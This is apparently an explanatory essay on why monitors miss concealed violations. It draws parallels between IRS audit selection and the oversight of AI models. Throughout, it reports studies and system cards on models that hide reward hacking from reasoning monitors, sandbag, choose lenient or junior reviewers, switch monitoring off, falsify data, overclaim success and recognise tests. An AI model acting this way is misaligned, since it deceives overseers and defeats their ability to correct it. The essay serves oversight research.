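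A fixed capability gap between an evader and its monitor can become safer or more dangerous as both improve. Suppose a monitor wins half its games against an equally capable evader, and the evader then gains 400 points of general capability. If each point of general capability adds half a point to the evader's skill at the game and a full point to the monitor's, the monitor's chance of winning drops to 24%, then returns to 50% once both models gain 400 more points. If those two rates are swapped, the chance drops to 9% and then to 3%.

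Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight of a model 400 points ahead would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These are projections from fitted lines, not observed catch rates, and they assume the best possible chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. The Debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The evaders misbehaved only because they were instructed to, so the games measure their ability to evade oversight, not their inclination to do so.

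### Capable monitors that overlook an easy clue

A generally capable monitor may still fail to check the right thing. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine language models as monitors of an assistant that might give one customer another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every such leak without a false alarm, but the nine monitors averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

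Xu found no sign that more capable monitors did better, although a test of nine models would have revealed only a large effect. Telling the monitors to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from monitors not making this check unless told to. The strongest monitors tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, and newer models might make the check unprompted.

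There is also a limit that no monitor can pass, however capable it is. For a monitor that sees one transcript at a time,

highest possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently transcripts from innocent and violating runs are distributed. It is 1 if the two kinds never look alike and 0 if they are indistinguishable. When the leaked value was as plausible as the customer's own, TV was 0, and the monitors did no better than guessing because nothing could.

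Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, may come close to this limit. A wrong answer can look the same whether the model was unable or unwilling to find the right one. If a more capable model gets better at making the two cases look alike, TV falls, and a stronger monitor cannot recover the information missing from the transcript.

### Hard tasks and long reasoning

The best reason to expect capable models to stay monitorable is that they may need to write down their reasoning for difficult tasks. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested this on 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size). The models tracked four letters as they were swapped between boxes and wrote out the arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one written arrangement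 with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the final answer followed from the altered step, the model was relying on what it had written.

In the Qwen3 family, the smallest models followed the alteration 16% to 18% of the time and the largest 97% to 100%. Much of this rise reflects competence, because a model that loses track of the boxes can't follow an altered step either. But the rise persisted when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to that point. For the versions of Qwen3 given further training after the initial stage, the rate rose from 44% to nearly 100%.

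None of the models could manage four or more swaps without writing the steps. With two swaps, accuracy without written steps rose from 9% in the smallest of those Qwen3 versions to 58% in the largest. This may explain why, as Xin notes, earlier studies often found that larger models depended less on their written reasoning. As models get stronger, more tasks become easy enough for them to do without writing the steps.

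How well a monitor works therefore depends on how hard the harmful task is for the particular model. For years to come, models may need to plan a long attack on a computer network in writing, but they may need no written planning to give subtly bad advice. Xin's models weren't concealing anything, and the experiment doesn't rule out that they also did some of the computation internally.

Other evidence on models that aren't trying to hide is fairly reassuring. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had a language model grade whether a person could follow the written reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored high on difficult benchmarks. The researchers say this measures default behaviour and recommend separate tests for models that deliberately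 evade monitoring.

Training a model to reason better does not reliably make it easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) followed models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. As one small model became more capable, its monitorability rose in mathematics but often fell in other subjects. For another, it fell in mathematics and rose in programming.

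A model can also score high either because it needs to reason in writing or because it merely tends to, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that existing tests don't separate the two. A monitor can count on seeing reasoning that the model needs to write down, but if writing it down is only a tendency, a later version may stop.

### GPT-6 Astra writes less down

OpenAI's recent frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, appears to be somewhat harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, compares the two using tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025). In these tests, a monitor answers a question about what the watched model did, such as whether a planted hint influenced its answer. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor identifies multiplied by the share of negative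 cases it clears, so a monitor that identifies 80% of the positive cases and clears 90% of the negative ones scores 0.72.

As in the original study, longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor, and monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions. But at most reasoning lengths, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, both from its reasoning alone and from the full transcript. The gap in reasoning-only scores narrowed when both models reasoned at length. At medium reasoning effort, Astra wrote much less reasoning than Sol and more often wrote almost none.

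Shorter reasoning explains most of the drop in monitorability, but not all of it. In two test environments, Astra was still harder to monitor than the other model when both wrote equally long reasoning. The planted information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Neither model was told to hide anything, so Astra's reasoning may have been less complete rather than deliberately misleading.

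Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of the gain was a real improvement, because Astra more often cited the planted information in its final answers. But in one environment, the score rose because Astra hid a violation less skilfully than Sol, the older model.

When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing any reasoning, the model could still do many more tasks than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can complete without writing its reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Xin identifies this as the change to watch for, because fewer tasks then require the model to write out its reasoning.

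In a test that bears more directly on concealment, OpenAI asks a model to solve a problem while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either. OpenAI tested 13 models in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, and they succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Larger open models did somewhat better, but control weakened as models reasoned for longer or went through more reinforcement learning. One model's score fell more than tenfold during training.

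Astra did not follow that pattern. When its reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens (fragments of words), it obeyed 60.9% of the time. At the same length, Sol obeyed 16.1% of the time and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. Astra's control also increased during reinforcement learning. These figures are for reasoning of similar length, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier range, but the difference between the three models is very large. OpenAI doesn't yet know the cause, but is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning during training.

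When OpenAI instructed Astra to sabotage a task and hide it, the model evaded reasoning-only monitors much more often than Sol did. It almost never evaded a sensitive monitor that also saw its actions. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning a task required inside unrelated text, so the argument from necessity still seems to hold for hard tasks.

The fall in monitorability also means that OpenAI's counts of flagged violations can't alone establish how much better Astra behaves than Sol. In simulations based on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by Sol, judging from the models' written reasoning. If both models had committed equally many and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's, it would have caught only 37% of Astra's. That drop seems too large to be the whole explanation, and tests based on the models' actions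 also suggest that Astra behaves better. On very hard hacking exercises, Sol attacked an off-limits decoy system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

### Models offered a choice of monitor

If a model is harder to monitor, a developer might ask it to report its own misbehaviour. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) gave four models a tool for doing this and tested them on three kinds of misbehaviour: following a misleading hint, using a supposedly leaked answer, and tailoring advice to a user's age or another personal attribute. GPT-5 read each full transcript and decided whether there was anything to report.

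When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that GPT-5 had identified. When the instructions required them to use the reporting tool at least once, the number of reports rose to 87% of the number of cases, and when the instructions tied the model's evaluation to using the tool, it rose to 147%. Many of the extra reports were unnecessary, since some models reported themselves more often than they misbehaved.

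Golchin and Wetter conclude that models never report high-severity misbehaviour, but their appendix shows that the models did report 478 cases that GPT-5 rated as medium or high severity. The models labelled 474 of these as low, and no report in the study carried the label "high". A reviewer who sorted the reports by severity might therefore never have reached cases that a reviewer reading every report would have seen.

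Golchin and Wetter also let the models choose who received a report. Offered an AI monitor and a human one, most models strongly preferred the AI. When the choice was between an AI monitor and three humans, described as junior, senior and lead, the models mainly chose the AI or the junior reviewer, seldom the senior, and almost never the lead. The tools were identical except for the monitor's name, so the researchers conclude that models look for the most lenient monitor.

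The choices fit that conclusion, but the models may also have chosen the AI because it would be quicker and would spare people the work, as they often wrote. Golchin and Wetter treat these reasons as invented because the tool descriptions don't mention speed or workload. But a model could have learned from its training data that a lead reviewer's time is scarce, and gone to the AI first for the same reason an office worker takes a small problem to a junior colleague. And when the researchers blocked the first two attempts to use the chosen tool, the most common sequence in the two-monitor set-up was to try the AI and then the human, in 42% of runs. Models that were determined to avoid people would probably have stopped after the first attempt.

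Some models also turned monitoring off. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 47% of runs with two monitors under this blocked-tool condition, while the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost never did. Pro was also among the models least likely to report themselves, and Flash was among the most likely. One pair of models is not enough to establish an effect of capability.

These results don't show that the models could hide misbehaviour from an outside monitor. The study counted only the cases GPT-5 found, so the results leave out any it missed, just as tax data leave out undetected violations. The study does show that developers can't rely very much on confessions from these four models.

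A comparison of two agents that operate computers suggests that completing more tasks doesn't make an agent better at reporting failure. In *CURA* (2026), the weaker agent completed 113 of 361 tasks and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one completed 290 and never declared failure, although it wrongly claimed success 64 times. Still, 81% of its success claims were correct, compared with 45% of the weaker agent's. The agents came from different model families, so capability may not explain the difference in reporting. The stronger agent may also have believed that it had finished the tasks it failed.

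### Models that recognise a test

Almost all of these measurements come from tests, and recent models often notice that they are being tested. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of this in the reasoning of 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra stated it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting.

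Anthropic reports a similar tendency in its own models. It says Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than its earlier models did. It also says Claude Mythos 5 recognizes tests at a significant rate but doesn't always say so. Counting written remarks therefore gives only a minimum for how often a model recognizes a test.

It is less clear whether models' recognition of testing rises steadily with size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a predictable increase across 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, but it excluded the Qwen family because of anomalous results. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen 2.5 and found an uneven pattern. The best probe score in that family was 0.71 for the smallest model, 0.79 at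 3 billion parameters and 0.69 at 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. In Gemma 2, the score fell from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.59 in the largest. Probes detect information about being tested inside a model, but the model may not act on it.

If a model behaves well when it recognises a test, the test will understate how often it misbehaves. Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about whether Astra is aligned, because Astra so often recognised that it was being evaluated and there was little time for testing.

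If a model recognises some tests and avoids violations in them, the effect on a monitor's measured miss rate depends on which violations disappear. Suppose a model that took every test for real work would commit 50 crude violations, of which the monitor catches 45, and 50 subtle ones, of which it catches 5. The true miss rate is 50%. If recognising tests removes half of each kind, the measured miss rate is still 50%, but it is based on fewer cases. If the model tends to recognise tests in situations where it would have been subtle, 40 subtle violations might disappear and no crude ones. The monitor would then miss 14 of the remaining 60, a measured miss rate of 23%.

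Tests that order a model to misbehave avoid this problem, because the model commits the violations whether or not it recognises the test. But it may hide them less carefully than it would if something were at stake, which would again make the monitor look more effective than it is.

A model may attack a system because it believes the system is fake, and so misbehave more in tests than in real use. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, but the institute could not tell how much this influenced Astra's attacks. A monitor may also accept a model's claim that its environment is not real, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5.

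OpenAI tried to remove the effect of test recognition by discarding every simulated task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of it. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated recognition is therefore less likely to explain the difference, but the filter can't remove runs in which a model recognised the test and didn't write it down.

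## What happens when past detections shape the next round

Tests like these measure one model against one monitor at one point in time. After deployment, both change, partly because of what the monitor has already found. An agency uses past detections to decide where to look next, and the people it catches may stop or may learn to hide better. An AI developer can change the monitored model directly by training it on the monitor's verdicts.

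### Following last year's finds

Suppose again that simple and concealed violations are equally common, with recognition rates of 0.8 and 0.1. An agency can examine 1,000 violators a year and, for simplicity, examines nobody innocent. It examines 500 of each kind in the first year, then divides each later year's examinations in proportion to how many of each kind it detected the year before.

| Year | Simple examined | Concealed examined | Simple found | Concealed found |
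|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 50 |
| 2 | 889 | 111 | 711 | 11 |
| 3 | 985 | 15 | 788 | 2 |
| 4 | 998 | 2 | 798 | 0 |

The violations stay the same from year to year, but in year 1 examiners find eight simple ones for every concealed one, only because simple ones are easier to recognise. In year 2, they also examine eight times as many simple cases as concealed ones, so the ratio of finds rises to 64 to 1. In year 3, it reaches 512 to 1. The share of examinations that end in a find rises from 45% to 80% over the same period, so the agency's managers would think the monitor was improving.

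The decline is slower if the agency counts all its past finds instead of only last year's. It would then examine 52 concealed violators in year 3 instead of 15, but the number would still shrink towards zero. Information from outside its own examinations helps more. If tips expose 50 violators of each kind every year and the agency counts them among its finds, examinations of concealed violators level off at about 66 a year.

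The IRS avoids much of this problem in its DIF scores by basing them on random audits. Adding ordinary examination results, as the inspector general proposed, would introduce the problem unless analysts corrected for how the IRS had chosen those cases.

### An urn model of police patrols

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed the same problem in software that uses crime records to direct patrols. They modelled it as an urn of red and black balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back, and send an officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of that colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

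If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods, the police never learn that it is. The share of red balls settles at a random value, and the odds of each value depend on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, every split is equally likely. If an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to one neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the other, the police eventually send every patrol to the second.

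Crimes that residents report also enter the records, wherever the officer is. If these reports match the true crime rates and count as much as police discoveries, the study's formula gives the 10% neighbourhood 46.4% of patrols, close to its 47.6% share of the crime. The gap grows when the neighbourhoods differ more or when the police rely more on their own discoveries.

Ensign and colleagues correct the error by discarding data on some of the crimes that police discover in places they visit often. If 90% of patrols go to one neighbourhood, the method discards 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. Survey statisticians get the same effect by keeping every observation and dividing it by its chance of selection.

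The researchers tested this with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. A fair split between the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded crime would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the first. The uncorrected urn eventually sent all patrols there, while the corrected one settled near that share. They also filtered the records going into PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police used, without changing the program. Its predictions were still noisy, but they varied around the correct ratio.

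In the tax example, the agency applies the correction by dividing finds by examinations. It gets rates of 0.8 and 0.1 every year, so it always examines 889 simple and 111 concealed violators. This stops the runaway feedback but leaves an eight-to-one split between two equally common kinds of violation. The correction assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and warn that their solution might not work without it. To reach an even split, the agency would also have to divide by the recognition rates, which it cannot learn from its own finds.

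### When retraining stops changing the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of models that influence the data they predict. In one example, a bank expects a borrower to default and so charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let *θ* stand for a model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the data that result when people act on its predictions. Retraining means fitting the next model to the data that the current one produced:

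*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the settings with the lowest average error on *D*(*θ*ₜ)

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data it produces.

A coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast shows the difference. Suppose that when a forecaster announces a chance of heads of 0.5 + *θ*, the true chance becomes 0.7 + 0.1*θ*. A forecast of about 72.2% is stable because the coin then lands heads 72.2% of the time. But a forecast of 75% has a slightly lower squared error. It raises the true chance to 72.5%, which makes the coin more predictable, and that more than offsets the error from forecasting a little too high.

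Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data and the error measure is suitably smooth and curved. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions strongly affect the data, a single stable model may not exist or may be very hard to compute, and studies random mixtures of models instead.

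In the tax example, a monitor can be stable and still miss every concealed violation. Suppose it is designed to predict which kind of violation examiners will find next, and it sends them only to simple cases. They find only simple violations, as predicted, so the monitor is stable. Its error is zero, so it is also performatively optimal. A monitor that sent examiners only to concealed cases would be stable too, but any mixture of the two drifts towards simple cases.

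*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that a model is stable when its own data cannot show that it is less than optimal. If an agency's monitor no longer changes when retrained, it may therefore be accurate, or the agency may have stopped collecting the evidence that would correct it.

### Scarce labels, hidden rules and imitation

The strategic classification results described earlier mostly concern a single round. Recent work studies designers who have to learn while their subjects keep adapting.

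*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) assumes that each label is expensive, as an audit is. The learner requests a label only when the current rule rejects a subject close to the boundary. Rejected subjects' features are genuine, because people have no reason to change them when passing would take more effort than it is worth. The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, so each halving of the error takes roughly the same number of extra labels.

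A tax agency that followed this method would examine only flagged returns. Balcan and Beyhaghi can ignore subjects who wrongly pass because, in their model, each has a mirror image who wrongly fails and provides the same information. They argue that their results don't depend critically on the exact distribution of subjects. But a partnership that successfully hides income is unlikely to have an honest mirror image among the flagged returns. The method also assumes an oracle that always gives the true label, so it reduces the number of examinations only if examiners can tell whether a return is honest.

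Hiding the rule from subjects can make it harder for the designer to learn a good one. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study subjects who don't know the current rule and guess it from past ones. The subjects give each past rule *γ* times the weight of the one after it. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the designer's mistakes by 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 if *γ* is 0.9, or by the largest number of starting profiles that subjects can make look alike.

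Part of the reason is that subjects who know they will fail leave their features alone, so the designer sees their true features. Subjects who are guessing may alter their features even when it doesn't help them pass, which distorts the data the designer learns from. These results don't imply that the IRS should publish its formulas. They describe worst cases for designers who don't randomise their rules, in a setting where subjects know all the old rules, whereas the IRS keeps even its old formulas secret.

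Most people can't calculate the best response to a scoring rule, but they can copy someone who has gamed it successfully. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and loan applicants who both adopt strategies that have been doing better than average. Lenders choose a moderate or a strict cut-off. Creditworthy applicants can apply as they are or pay to strengthen their applications. Applicants who aren't creditworthy can fake their finances at a low cost or improve them at a higher one.

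When moderate lenders can't detect fakes and half the applicants are creditworthy, every starting point the researchers tried led to the same outcome. All lenders become strict, all creditworthy applicants pay to look better, and all the others keep faking even though strict lenders turn them down. Those applicants fake because it costs less than really improving, and strict lenders would reject them either way.

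If 85% of applicants are creditworthy, lenders can also settle on the moderate cut-off and let every faker through, because a stricter one would lose them too many good customers. They did so from 15% of starting points, and doubling the profit on a good loan raised that share to 30%. Tax agencies may face similar incentives, since most taxpayers report nearly all their income.

Better detection changes the outcome. When moderate lenders can recognise every fake, 96% of starting points lead to a state in which creditworthy applicants pay nothing extra and the others improve their creditworthiness instead of faking it. When lenders can't recognise every fake but strict ones tell rejected applicants how to qualify, the system sometimes cycles between faking and strictness. Couto and colleagues also find that lenders who retrain faster can end up in a state where faking prevails, so frequent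 updates don't make up for failing to recognise fakes.

### People who stop, and people who learn

In the tax example, violators don't change their behavior after the agency catches them. Real taxpayers often pay more tax for years after an audit, though audits by mail can have the opposite effect. An audit can also teach someone what examiners check. If the plumber's examiner only compares her bank deposits with her receipts, she learns that the agency is less likely to detect cash she doesn't deposit.

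Deterrence changes the mix of violators who remain. Suppose there are 10,000 simple and 10,000 concealed violators, everyone the agency catches stops for good, and nobody new starts. If the agency uses its past finds to decide whom to examine, as in the table, it will catch about 3,500 simple violators and 63 concealed ones in five years. The total number of violators falls by 18%, but concealed violators now make up 60% of those who remain, and the agency is examining almost none of the concealed ones.

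### Training a model against its monitor

An AI developer can use a monitor's verdicts to change the model itself, which a tax agency cannot do to the people it punishes. When the developer includes the verdict in the score that the model receives during reinforcement learning, training makes flagged behaviour less likely.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) is an early demonstration of how penalizing detected cheating can teach a model to hide it. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. A second language model read its written reasoning, and the researchers lowered the reward when that reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. At first the model cheated less. After more training, it still cheated at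 a significant rate but no longer wrote about it, so the monitor stopped detecting the cheating.

This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training makes higher-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.5, since some fail, and cheating earns 1. The monitor subtracts 1 if the model's reasoning mentions the cheat. Each round of training multiplies each behaviour's share by 1 plus its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

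| | Honest | Cheats and mentions it | Cheats without mentioning it | All cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| After 5 rounds | 88% | 3% | 9% | 12% |
| After 10 rounds | 69% | 0.3% | 31% | 31% |

Total cheating falls and then rises above its starting level, while the cheating the monitor can detect almost disappears. The model in this example has no information about the monitor. It sometimes leaves the cheat out of its reasoning by chance, and those attempts score best.

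Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring such pressures in real training, so researchers can identify which ones make a trait more common. This helps developers choose a remedy, since one who assumes a model is scheming might overlook a grader that rewards silence.

If the developer also retrains the monitor, the two problems combine. By round 10 in the example, about 99% of cheating goes unmentioned. If reviewers recognise only the cheating that the model mentions, they will label the rest as benign, and the next monitor will learn to do the same.

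A developer can create a similar pressure without penalising the model. Suppose two versions of a model each commit 100 violations, and the monitor catches 80 of the first version's and 40 of the second's. A developer who releases the version with fewer flags has chosen the one that is harder to monitor.

### Google's accidental experiment

In October 2026, Google reported the same effect in a training run not designed to study it. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

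Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. Among the shortcuts it took, the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

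A developer who counted only the words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If we treat the 26% as the growth in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because Google measured the words, the solutions and the unmentioned shortcuts in different ways.

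For comparison, Google did a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty, rather than longer training, made the model mention shortcuts less often. But the run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Most shortcuts were also still visible at the end.

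Reasoning can become less informative even without such penalties. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can each increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Better initial training and some design changes also let models do more without writing out their reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

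### When penalties remove the behaviour

Penalties sometimes work. Baker and colleagues found that light training against the monitor made their model both more capable and better behaved, and the problem came with heavier training. The table has the same pattern. After five rounds the model cheats less than at the start, so a developer who stopped there would have gained something. But the developer would have trouble knowing when to stop, because the cheating that the monitor can see keeps falling whether or not total cheating does.

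For a penalty to keep working, the hidden version of the behaviour must also score worse than honesty. If some other check, such as rerunning the program with different tests, catches unmentioned cheating with probability *q* and costs the model a penalty *P*, then cheating earns 1 − *qP* on average. This is less than the 0.5 that honest attempts earn when

*q* × *P* > 0.5

The check must catch more than half of the hidden cheating if the penalty is 1, and more than a quarter if it is 2. A monitor that reads only the reasoning catches none of it, so even a very large penalty won't help. The requirement also falls when honest work earns more. If the tasks were easy enough for honest attempts to earn 0.9, the check would need to catch only 10% of hidden cheating with a penalty of 1.

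This calculation assumes that training affects only the behaviour it scores, which may be too simple. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment in which researchers instructed a model to cheat, threw away every answer in which it did, and trained on the rest with the instruction removed. The trained model cheated more than before. The remaining answers were honest, but the reasoning behind them still focused on how to pass the tests, and training reinforced that too. This method produced more cheating than standard training in every base model they tried. Catching every bad answer may therefore not be enough if the reasoning behind the good ones leans towards cheating.

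## Ways to find what the monitor misses

Ranking returns by the amount at stake, auditing often enough that faking isn't worthwhile, and keeping a monitor's verdicts out of a model's training all fix real faults, but they don't help an examiner who looks at a concealed violation and doesn't recognise it. To catch such violations, an agency needs better examinations or evidence that the violator doesn't control. It also needs a way to learn how often its examinations fail.

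### Reports from someone with no stake

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, half of whom were randomly chosen for a thorough audit. People rarely evaded tax on income that an employer or bank had reported to the authorities, but evaded much more on income that only they reported. The low rate for income reported by others is easier to believe than the low rates among rich Americans, because the Danish auditors could compare the return with somebody else's figure. With an outside report, a computer can flag a mismatch and the examiner needs no special skill to recognise it.

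To be a reliable check on a taxpayer's income, a report to the IRS has to come from someone independent of the taxpayer. A partnership tells the IRS what each owner earned, but the owners may control the partnership. For other income, such as a plumber's cash jobs, no third party files a report.

In 2010, Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which extended outside reporting to foreign banks and investment funds. They must identify US taxpayers' accounts, including those held through a foreign shell company. An institution that refuses faces a 30% tax on payments it receives from US sources. After a transition in 2014 and 2015, about 45,000 institutions reported 4.5 million accounts for 2018, according to *The Offshore World According to FATCA* (Johannesen, Reck and colleagues, 2023).

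These accounts held about $4 trillion, almost half of it in tax havens. About 62% of the top 0.01% by income owned one, directly or through a partnership or similar business, but only about 7% appeared on the earlier lists of people who disclosed accounts. Most of the difference is probably not evasion, since owning a foreign account is legal and many investment funds are based in the Cayman Islands. But the IRS now knows about accounts that random audits had almost no chance of finding.

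The reports still leave large gaps. For almost 40% of the assets, banks gave no taxpayer number or one that doesn't clearly match a single owner. They reported no income for 45% of the accounts, though the researchers conclude that the wealth in them probably earned a good deal. Other studies they cite found that some people moved money into property and art, which banks don't report. It is also unclear how much more tax people pay because of the law, which the study did not try to measure.

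We have better figures for the earlier crackdown. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) estimates that it led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion, which brought in $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year in extra tax. Most came forward outside the amnesty and never admitted evading tax. Equitable Growth's *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution* says the lists of people who disclosed accounts probably capture only 10% to 15% of all offshore evasion.

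Before FATCA, the IRS had few ways to learn of a hidden account other than from a whistleblower, a court-ordered summons or the owner. Tips are especially useful because they don't depend on what examiners can recognise, but they need a witness, so they are more likely to expose a bank with hundreds of clients than someone who hides money alone. Nobody inside an AI model can report it, but outsiders can still make a developer look again, as METR's investigation did when it led Anthropic to the fourth intrusion. That is only one case, and the intrusion was not concealed.

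### Examiners who understand partnerships

When no outsider has the figures, someone has to open the books. Hess, Black and colleagues (2025), in *The Spiderweb of Partnership Tax Structures*, traced the ownership of almost all US partnerships for 2013 to 2015. About 80% were simple, with individuals as the direct owners. The rest were complex, with other businesses or trusts somewhere in the chain. The researchers then compared the results of 16,699 audits using

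return = tax on proposed assessments / (examiners' hours × hourly pay × 1.68)

where the 1.68 adds overheads. Audits of complex partnerships returned about $20 per dollar and audits of simple ones about $10. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.4 to 11.6.

Complex partnerships were slightly less likely to owe anything after an audit, but owed more when they did. The time examiners spent may explain part of this. Many audits of complex partnerships ended within a few hours with no change, while those that took more than 200 hours were more likely to produce a large assessment. Long audits may find more because examiners look harder, but examiners may also keep going because they have already found something. Only the first explanation implies that spending more time on the audits that ended early would find more tax owed.

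Hess and colleagues also tested whether skilled tax planners explain the lower chance of an assessment, and found little sign that they do. Among partnerships with a partner earning over $1 million, or with a large specialist tax preparer, complexity made no significant difference. But this test compares partnerships within each group, so it would not detect skilled planners who escape assessment equally often with simple and complex structures.

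The $20 return does not apply to the very largest partnerships, because Hess and colleagues had to leave out one web of more than two million linked entities, which included many financial firms. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2023), more than 80% of audits of large partnerships for tax years 2010 to 2018 ended with no change, and the rest had an average adjustment of minus $264,000.

The IRS then tried a more specialised approach, using an AI model to score 282,884 returns for tax year 2021 on risks that tax specialists had identified. It eventually chose 82 of the largest partnerships to examine, and specialists advised on each return before an examiner received it. By the end of 2025, 36 of these examinations had closed, and 33 had found nothing to change, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026).

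The selection model may need more work, as TIGTA suggests. But the 92% no-change rate can't show whether selection or examination went wrong, because honest partnerships and failed examinations both produce a no-change result. The first cases to close are also probably not typical, because many complex audits end quickly with no change. If all 43 examinations still under way led to adjustments, the rate would fall to 42%.

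Finding suspicious returns also helps little without people to examine them. In 2023, the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets didn't add up. It received no reply from 163 and rejected the explanations of another 182. It examined none of these 345, because two rounds of review used up much of the time the law allows and the staff had other priorities. The programme for such businesses lost more than a fifth of its 1,079 employees during 2025.

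### Spending part of the budget at random

Random examinations give an agency information about returns its monitor would never select. The agency can spend a share of its budget, *ε*, on returns drawn at random, which statisticians call exploration, and the rest on returns with the highest predicted yield.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, simulated this using data from IRS random audits for 2006 to 2014. Each year, a program chose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000. It received the results a year later and used them to refit its model. It also had to estimate the average amount misreported across the whole pool.

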